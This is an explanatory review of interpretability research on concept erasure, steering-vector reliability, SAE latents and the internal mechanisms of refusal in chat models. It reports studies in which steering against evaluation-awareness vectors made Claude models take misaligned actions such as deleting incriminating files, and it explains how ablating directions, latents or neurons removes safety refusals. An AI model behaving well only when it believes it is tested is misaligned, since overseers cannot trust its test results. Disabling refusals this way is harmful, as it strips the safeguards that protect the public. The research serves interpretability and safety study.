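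Later layers can recover an erased concept from other tokens, so *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer, starting with the first. The researcher has to fit each edit with the earlier edits in place, because those edits change the activations that later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A less careful linear method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone. A researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

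### When to stop

Before starting, the researcher should choose the layers and token positions that the claim covers and set aside new test prompts. The test then goes as follows:

1. Ablate the unit and measure the behaviour, with a matched control for comparison.
2. With the ablation in place, measure what each later component adds directly to the output. Ablate any component whose contribution has grown together with the original unit. In the example, this would find head B without a search through all pairs of heads, of which GPT-2 small has 10,296.
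3. Train new classifiers on the ablated activations, including at least one nonlinear type, and test them on new examples. Repeat this within important groups of inputs, such as each profession.
4. If a classifier beats guessing, enlarge the ablated unit and train new classifiers again. Reusing the old ones isn't enough, because they may look only at directions that are already gone.
5. Repeat the classifier test at later layers and other token positions. If the information reappears, find the components that write it there, or erase it at those sites too.
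6. Stop when the behaviour is at its baseline, the classifiers do no better than guessing, and further ablations have no more effect than matched controls.

A researcher who claims only that the behaviour stops can skip the classifiers, but should still look for backups, which may become active on other prompts. A claim that the information is gone requires complete removal, which may be impossible. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other useful information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a concept in an encrypted form that no feasible classifier would find.

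## Testing reliability across inputs and setups

An intervention can have the intended effect on average and still do nothing, or the opposite, on many individual inputs. Suppose a researcher steers a model on ten prompts and measures how far the logit difference moves towards the target answer. It rises by 2 on seven prompts and falls by 1 on the other three. The mean shift is

(7 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.1

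The mean would be the same if every prompt had moved by 1.1, which would be a much better result. A confidence interval around the mean doesn't reveal the difference. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so a paper could report a significant effect. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.0 to 1.2, but 300 prompts would still move the wrong way.

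The researcher should therefore plot the shift on each prompt, which would show the two clusters, and report the share of prompts that shifted the wrong way, here 30 per cent. If the outcome is generated text rather than a logit, the researcher should sample several responses per prompt, because a single response can look like a reversal by chance.

The unit also depends on chance. A direction depends on which examples the researcher drew, and an SAE or a DAS subspace depends on its random starting weights. Repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds makes it possible to compute an interval that includes this variation. If five seeds gave mean shifts of 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.0, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 0.4 to 1.4. Testing one vector on more prompts would not show whether another draw of examples would have produced a much weaker vector.

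### Early evidence on steering vectors

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual prompts, whereas early papers mostly reported averages. They applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to 40 datasets of two-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They steered each prompt at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers as a function of strength. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt.

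In several datasets, almost half the prompts had negative slopes. The distribution of slopes also varied, with one cluster for corrigibility and two for preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

The answer format explained part of this variation. Some datasets were easier to steer when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training examples. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias, because it affects how much steering changes the model's answer, not how the model answers without steering.

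They also tested vectors on prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instruction tended to be easy with it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy in the other (0.77), so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, so they may be less reliable for producing behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

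### Predicting which directions will be unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training activations. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, using 250 training examples and 500 test prompts for each vector. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets.

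Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Depending on the format, steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of test prompts the wrong way, and no format was clearly the best. Vectors produced by different formats from the same questions had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so very different directions can be about equally unreliable.

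Two measurements predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the final vector. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the final vector is their mean, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the mean represents neither pair well.

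The second is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's readings along the vector. If the means are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. It falls to 1 when both standard deviations are 2, and the groups then overlap heavily.

Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer reversals. A researcher can calculate both before steering, from the activations already collected to build the vector. But the measures predict which behaviours will be unreliable, not which prompts, and the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in one model.

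*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, also measured how many examples it takes to get a stable vector. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. This somewhat overstates their stability, because the 150 pairs came from the same 500. Still, with 200 or more examples, the vector hardly changes from one draw to another. More data doesn't make it reliable, though, because a third of prompts still move the wrong way.

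The thesis also found that trained classifiers could separate the two groups with little or no overlap, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. But it measured this separation on the same 1,000 points used to train the classifiers, and a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups when there are so few points in 4,096 dimensions. The result therefore isn't evidence of a clean underlying direction.

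### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

A steering effect can appear on nearly every input without being the intended effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built CAA vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

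If A now means "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", a vector meant to push the model from "taboo" towards "expected" should favour A if it follows the meaning and C if it follows the letter. The table gives the average shift in log-likelihood for all six assignments of meanings to letters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards original letter | Shift towards original meaning | Pairs that moved towards original letter |
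|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 100% |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 97.0% |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 96.9% |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 94.4% |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 93.8% |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 97.6% |

The two explanations predict the same result under the original assignment, so a standard test can't distinguish them. The letter effect was larger under every other assignment. In the last two rows, where all three meanings change letters, steering moved the model away from the intended meaning on average.

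Meaning probably still had some effect. If only the letter mattered, the shifts towards the original meaning in the last two rows should average about −1.5, half the size of the letter effect and in the opposite direction, but they average −0.65.

Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on the position of an option's label in its series than on the row where the option appeared. For example, a vector trained towards C favoured Z or 3. This held for all four models, though the new labels weakened the effect. In this larger test, the effect in Qwen depended more on an option's meaning than on its label, unlike in the other three models.

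To find which part of the steering vector was responsible, the researchers calculated which small changes in activations most affect the choice between letters and combined the main ones into a subspace of at most 16 dimensions. The part of the vector inside this subspace had only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared norm but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0 per cent. The 96.3 per cent isn't surprising, because the researchers built the subspace to affect letters, but the 1.0 per cent shows that the rest of the vector contributed little to the effect. Removing the letter part didn't make the vector follow meaning any better.

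The letter effect also depended on where the vector came from. It fell by 98 per cent when Gao and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that the most effective vectors tend to come from activations that reflect what the model is about to do. Just before answering a multiple-choice question, the model is about to produce a letter, which may be why vectors recorded at that point score so well on such tests.

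The result varies by task. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect again favoured the letter. On a third dataset, where models judged actions as bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. A researcher therefore has to run the test for each new task, but repeating it takes little work because the vector stays the same.

Multiple-choice results can also fail to hold for open-ended answers. Gao and colleagues reran published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models and had three judge models score the open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score, in line with the small drop Panickssery and colleagues had found, but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on open-ended ones.

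### SAE latents under small changes

Much of the early evidence for steering with SAE latents came from striking individual examples. In one, Anthropic's researchers clamped a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". This example shows only that steering worked for a single latent, strength and prompt.

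Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce these results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026). Basic steering worked, but it was sensitive to the layer, strength and context. They also had difficulty telling latents for similar themes apart. The replication doesn't refute the original examples, because Claude 3 Sonnet is a different model with a far larger SAE, of up to 34 million latents, but it does make those examples weak evidence for what will happen in another model.

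Sets of latents face a further problem, because the set that is active for a concept can change with the wording. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a study from August 2026, started from the idea that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Adding "yellow" should therefore activate new latents without switching off those for "shovel". They wrote 200 sequences of prompts, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded the active latents at the noun's own tokens. Their measure is

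lost share = latents active for the plain noun but not the longer phrase / latents active for the plain noun

If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active for "shovel" and latents 1, 3, 5 and 6 for "yellow shovel", latents 2 and 4 are lost, so the lost share is 50 per cent. In toy models with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original latents when a second feature was added. In real language models, Bolik and colleagues found that the set of active latents changed much more than a person would say the concept had.

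Some loss is expected because a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, and each new one has to displace another. Counting latents as simply on or off also treats the loss of a very weak activation the same as the loss of a strong one. The study measured which latents were active, not the effect of steering or ablating them. But ablating an inactive latent does nothing, so a set chosen on "shovel" could miss part of the concept in "yellow shovel". Before relying on such a set, a researcher can make small edits to the test prompts and count how many of its latents stay active.

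### Fourteen vectors for evaluation awareness

Several units can all change the behaviour a researcher measures but differ in their effect on the behaviour that matters. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that during safety tests, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

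The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were decoder directions of SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each vector in turn, on scenarios where the model could misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files.

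| Test | Unsteered runs that mention being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing significantly less often, but their effects on misaligned actions differed. Some left the rate of misaligned actions at zero, while the most effective raised it to 8–9 per cent. Measuring only mentions of testing would have missed this difference. Steering with ten random latents of the same length as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

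Small differences between the vectors mean little, because a vector with a true misaligned-action rate of 3 per cent would produce no misaligned actions on 100 prompts about one time in twenty. Differences in steering strength may also account for some of the variation, because the ten latent directions had the same length, but Anthropic multiplied the four prompt-based vectors by a constant without first making their lengths equal.

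Anthropic suggests that some of the vectors may mainly affect whether the model mentions a test, and others whether it recognises one. Some may also carry information about ethical behaviour, though neither the prompts nor the latents' labels refer to it. The same interventions increased misaligned actions considerably more in a version of the model from earlier in training.

Results for later models are mixed, so a result from one Claude model is a poor guide to the next. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering in Claude Opus 4.5 again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling these tests, and Hua guesses that Opus therefore relied less on awareness of being tested as a cue to behave well. The steering also left some mentions of testing in place, so it may not have fully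 suppressed that awareness. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing such directions in Claude Mythos, a later model, did increase misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse.

### Which units have been tested

Most of the evidence on reliability concerns single directions:

| Unit | Reliability tests |
|---|---|
| Direction | Effects on individual prompts in up to 40 datasets; changes of prompt, answer label, task and model |
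| SAE latent | Changes of layer, strength and context in Llama 3.1 8B; several safety tests and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Set of latents | Which latents stay active when the wording changes |
| Attention heads | Reassigned answer letters in three models; reruns with more examples; a change in the order of evidence |
| Subspace | New answer labels for the letter part of a CAA vector; accuracy of DAS on held-out pairs |
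| Neuron or full layer | Hardly any |

The results for heads also raise doubts about reliability. Gao and colleagues steered attention heads with a version of inference-time intervention, and its effect again followed the letter more than the meaning. They tested it in only three of their four models because it produced no average gain in the fourth, even with the original letters. A larger rerun only partly reproduced Huang's results for copying heads, and heads chosen for one order of evidence often failed on another.

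Any unit needs a separate test of steering strength, because the same vector can steer for different tasks at different strengths. Researchers have looked for reversals mainly in directions, so the high rate of reversals there doesn't show that directions are less reliable than neurons or latents. A fair comparison would steer with a neuron, a latent and a direction on the same 36 datasets, at strengths that give equal average effects, and count the prompts on which each has the opposite of the intended effect.

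## Refusal studied with different units

Chat models refuse many requests, some because they are dangerous and others because the model can't fulfil them. Researchers have studied refusal through directions, SAE latents, attention heads and neurons. They have described it as one direction, many directions, or a set of redundant latents, and these descriptions seem incompatible.

### One direction

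Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Projecting this direction out of the residual stream largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

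The experiments show that a direction that controls refusal exists, but they don't rule out others. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent either how dangerous an instruction is or whether the model refuses it, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in both.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to train directions that would cause refusal when added and, when ablated, prevent refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The drop was 40 per cent smaller on average with the trained directions, so part of it came from using difference-in-means to estimate the direction.

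They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. The regions are cones:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The vectors *bᵢ* are at right angles to each other. The cone allows only nonnegative values of λᵢ, while a subspace would also allow negative ones. For example, if *b₁* = (1, 0) and *b₂* = (0, 1), the subspace is the whole plane, and the cone is the quarter where neither coordinate is negative.

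Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest samples became less effective as the dimension grew. So it is only roughly true that every direction in a larger cone has the effect.

A cone can form around a single direction, so the cone does not show that refusal has five parts or that the single-direction account is wrong. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever the projection of its activation onto (1, 1)/√2 is above 6. A harmful request gives an activation of (7, 7), and a harmless one gives (1, 1).

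| Direction | In the cone? | Reading on the harmful request after ablation | Reading on the harmless request after adding 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 4.9: answers | 7.1: refuses |
| (0, 1) | yes | 4.9: answers | 7.1: refuses |
| (1, 1)/√2 | yes | 0: answers | 9.4: refuses |
| (1, −1)/√2 | no | 9.9: refuses | 1.4: answers |

This model uses one number, yet every direction in a two-dimensional cone has both effects. The cones therefore show that more than one direction works, but not that one direction is insufficient. Arditi and colleagues had not established that only one direction works.

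### Representational independence

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other, because a later layer can read from one and write to the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions *r* and *v* are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

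cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

Here *x with v ablated* is the activation vector from a run in which *v* has also been projected out of the earlier layers. The researchers penalised departures from these equations and found several directions nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each prevented refusal far more often than random vectors did, though the effect weakened with each new direction. Ablating several together had more effect than ablating one.

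This suggests that several mechanisms contribute to refusal, and it is better evidence than the cones are. In the two-dimensional example, ablating (1, 0) halves the reading along the direction the model uses. By contrast, ablating a representationally independent direction prevents refusal while leaving the difference-in-means reading almost unchanged, so refusal can't depend on that reading alone.

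Still, the condition covers only the last token of the prompt, and the mechanisms may converge later in the model. The training also favours similarity, because every other direction had to reproduce texts that Wollschläger and colleagues generated with the difference-in-means direction. Independence also does not show that the model normally uses a direction. They found inputs that lowered the reading along one of the independent directions, so text can affect it, but they had optimised those inputs to do so.

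### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of non-compliance in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that exceed the model's abilities, treat it as human, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

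For each category, Joad and colleagues estimated a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. Different samples from the same category gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities usually above 0.95. Between categories, they describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma 2 9B, similarities across the 55 pairs of categories range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57, and the safety categories are closest to each other.

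A similarity near 0.5 is hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then be 60 degrees apart, which is a similarity of 0.5, even if the categories had nothing else in common.

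Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used separate harmless prompts for each kind of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic: one that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than nearly all those that Joad and colleagues found between safety and other categories. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer, because these figures are from the layer where the two directions were most alike.

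The two kinds of refusal weren't interchangeable, however. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent.

### Steering towards refusal

Joad and colleagues next steered towards refusal along each of the 11 directions. They report nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. These are the ranges across all 11 directions in Gemma:

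| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| Second | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| Third | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| Strongest | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The main comparison uses the strongest setting, where the model refuses nearly everything, so any unit that had this effect would get the same scores. Over-refusal varies most between directions at the third strength, and according to an appendix, their curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. All the points might still lie on one curve, but these results are a weak test of that because the refusal rate for harmful requests is near its maximum throughout.

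The baseline is also uncertain. The paper states that both rates start at 50 per cent without steering and then rise, but over-refusal at the weakest steering strength is well below 50 per cent. In one table for Llama, the unsteered model refuses 44 per cent of harmful requests and 26 per cent of harmless ones.

The directions also changed the reasons given in refusals. In Gemma, every refusal cited the model's own limitations when steering used the direction for requests that treat the model as human, and safety or ethics when it used the direction for general safety requests. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the "human" direction most often produced safety refusals.

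### Where the text and the ablation tables disagree

According to the paper's text, ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse but leaves roughly 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in four other categories. An appendix table also shows the collapse, but with 11 to 49 per cent of refusals remaining in those four categories. The main ablation table has a very different result for the general safety direction. The figures below are the percentages of refusals that stopped, on prompts from all 11 categories.

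| Ablated direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety, main table | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Mixture of all categories, main table | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Mixture of all categories, appendix average over five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

Ablating the safety direction in Gemma stopped only 2.5 per cent of safety refusals, so the other categories can't explain its low figures. Perhaps the text and the main table describe different safety directions.

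The results for the mixture matter more, because Joad and colleagues use them as evidence that all the categories share a component. According to the appendix, the high figures in the main table came from directions estimated from other sets of prompts. The Qwen figure came from a single safety dataset, so it isn't evidence for mixing categories. The mixture's average effect is still well above that of most single-category directions, but varies widely from sample to sample.

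### The shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues examined SAE latents to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each category, they ranked latents in Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They kept the top 1,000 at each of three layers and described a small core shared by all the categories and a longer tail of specialised latents.

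Their totals give the opposite proportions. At each layer, about 880 latents are on all 11 lists and about 300 are on only some. The figure of about 880 can't be right either, because another set of tables lists pairs of categories that share only 731 to 787 latents, depending on the layer, and the set shared by all 11 categories can't be larger than the set shared by any two.

The long lists may also exaggerate the overlap. An SAE activates few latents at each token, so many could be inactive on every prompt and tie at a score of zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents score above zero, latents tied at zero would fill the rest of each list, and they could be the same ones every time.

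A smaller test provides better evidence for shared structure. Steering with the average decoder direction of a category's top ten latents also raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects.

Taken alone, the paper suggests that models have many refusal directions that lead to one decision. The style tests in Gemma support the claim that there are many directions. The evidence for a single decision is weaker because it comes mainly from saturated steering and from a core whose size is uncertain.

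### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two directions.

A task called reply inversion can distinguish a general push towards refusal from a belief that a request is harmful. It follows a request with a question about whether the request is harmful, which the model has to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A general push towards refusal should favour "No", while a belief that the request is harmful should favour "Certainly". On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction moved models towards "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction tended not to reverse their judgement.

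The harmfulness result is more convincing because the answer moved away from "No", the word that sounds like a refusal. For the refusal direction, "No" could be the model's judgement of the request or simply a refusal. In the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao adds that without the restriction to two answers, the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines.

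These experiments imply that the direction Arditi and colleagues found may mix a judgement of harm with a decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues independently support this in an appendix. They compared the usual direction, computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, with one computed from refused and answered requests that were all harmless. If both represented refusal itself, they should be similar, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.10.

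Harm and refusal directions are more clearly separated in some models than in others. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities between the two of 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum, so in some of those models they are almost the same direction.

### Dormant refusal latents

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of SAE latents whose ablation makes a model answer harmful requests. Ablating these sets stopped refusal on 70 per cent of 861 harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active latents stopped refusal on none of the prompts in Llama and five in Gemma.

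Many of the selected latents were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive latent should do nothing, yet when Prakash and colleagues left these latents out of the ablated sets, the success rates fell to 43 and 12 per cent. Their explanation is that the inactive latents become active once the others are ablated. On this evidence alone, refusal would look like a network with backups, similar to the backup heads in GPT-2.

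But the positions where the latents become active complicate that account. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on the fixed tokens that surround the user's message, and nearly all of those were active on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so activations at the first token can't depend on the request, and latents active there can't be backup detectors of harm. They may instead supply a constant that is necessary for refusal at later tokens. In Gemma, the dormant latents became active on a wider range of tokens, so this objection is weaker.

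Prakash and colleagues also note that SAEs trained from different random seeds share only about 30 per cent of their latents, so another SAE could give a different list. The harm categories people assigned to the latents matched those based on activations only 13 per cent of the time.

A latent's activity during refusals is weak evidence of its role. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an apology latent in a small model. The latent was active on 97 per cent of refusals, but amplifying its decoder direction never made the model open with an apology. Another latent produced the first word of refusals, and it was the only one in the decomposition with a tested causal role.

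### Heads and neurons

Studies of attention heads suggest that the refusal mechanism is distributed. In a small test that excluded MLPs, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single head or attention layer necessary for refusal. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to score each head's output and found that some heads push towards refusal and others against it.

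Neuron studies suggest that refusal depends on a small set of neurons. In Qwen3-4B, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 neurons whose ablation reduced the logit gap between refusing and complying by 64 per cent. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent. Copying the 50 neurons' values from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six. Effects vary between models, though. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ablated a small share of MLP activations in eight models, and refusal rates fell from 78–93 per cent to 2–58 per cent.

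Refusal can depend on a few dozen neurons and also be represented by a direction, because a direction in the residual stream can be the sum of what many neurons and heads write. The neuron results alone might lead someone to look only for the neurons. One could test whether the two accounts fit together by ablating the neurons, restoring the activation's component along the direction, and checking whether refusal returns.

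How refusal is measured can also change the conclusion. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) counted refusals in ten vision-language models both by matching stock phrases and with a judge model. In two of the models, ablating the safety neurons mainly removed the stock phrases and had much less effect on the decision to refuse, so a phrase count alone would have exaggerated the neurons' role.

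### Which disagreements are about the model

Some of these conflicts would disappear if researchers used the same unit, data and measure. Others would remain, because they concern how models work.

| Disagreement | Main source | Test that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal direction or a cone of them | Unit: one line can have an effect that other lines share | None needed, unless someone claims that the direction is unique |
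| A few neurons or one direction | Unit: neurons can write the direction | Ablate the neurons and restore the reading along the direction |
| How similar the directions for different refusals are | Data: shared or separate harmless prompts | Estimate all 11 directions with matched prompts for each category |
| Whether all directions give the same trade-off | Measure: nearly all the refusal rates are close to the ceiling | Compare over-refusal where every direction gives the same, moderate refusal rate |
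| Whether an ablation changes the decision or the wording | Measure, and differences between models | Have a judge model score complete responses |
| Whether harmfulness and refusal are separate | The model, and how researchers choose examples | Collect refused and answered examples of both harmful and harmless requests in each model |
| Whether several mechanisms produce refusal | The model | Train independent directions on different target texts, then check them against swaps of the whole activation vector |
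| Whether dormant latents are backups | The model, and the SAE | Ablate only at tokens after the request begins, using several SAEs |
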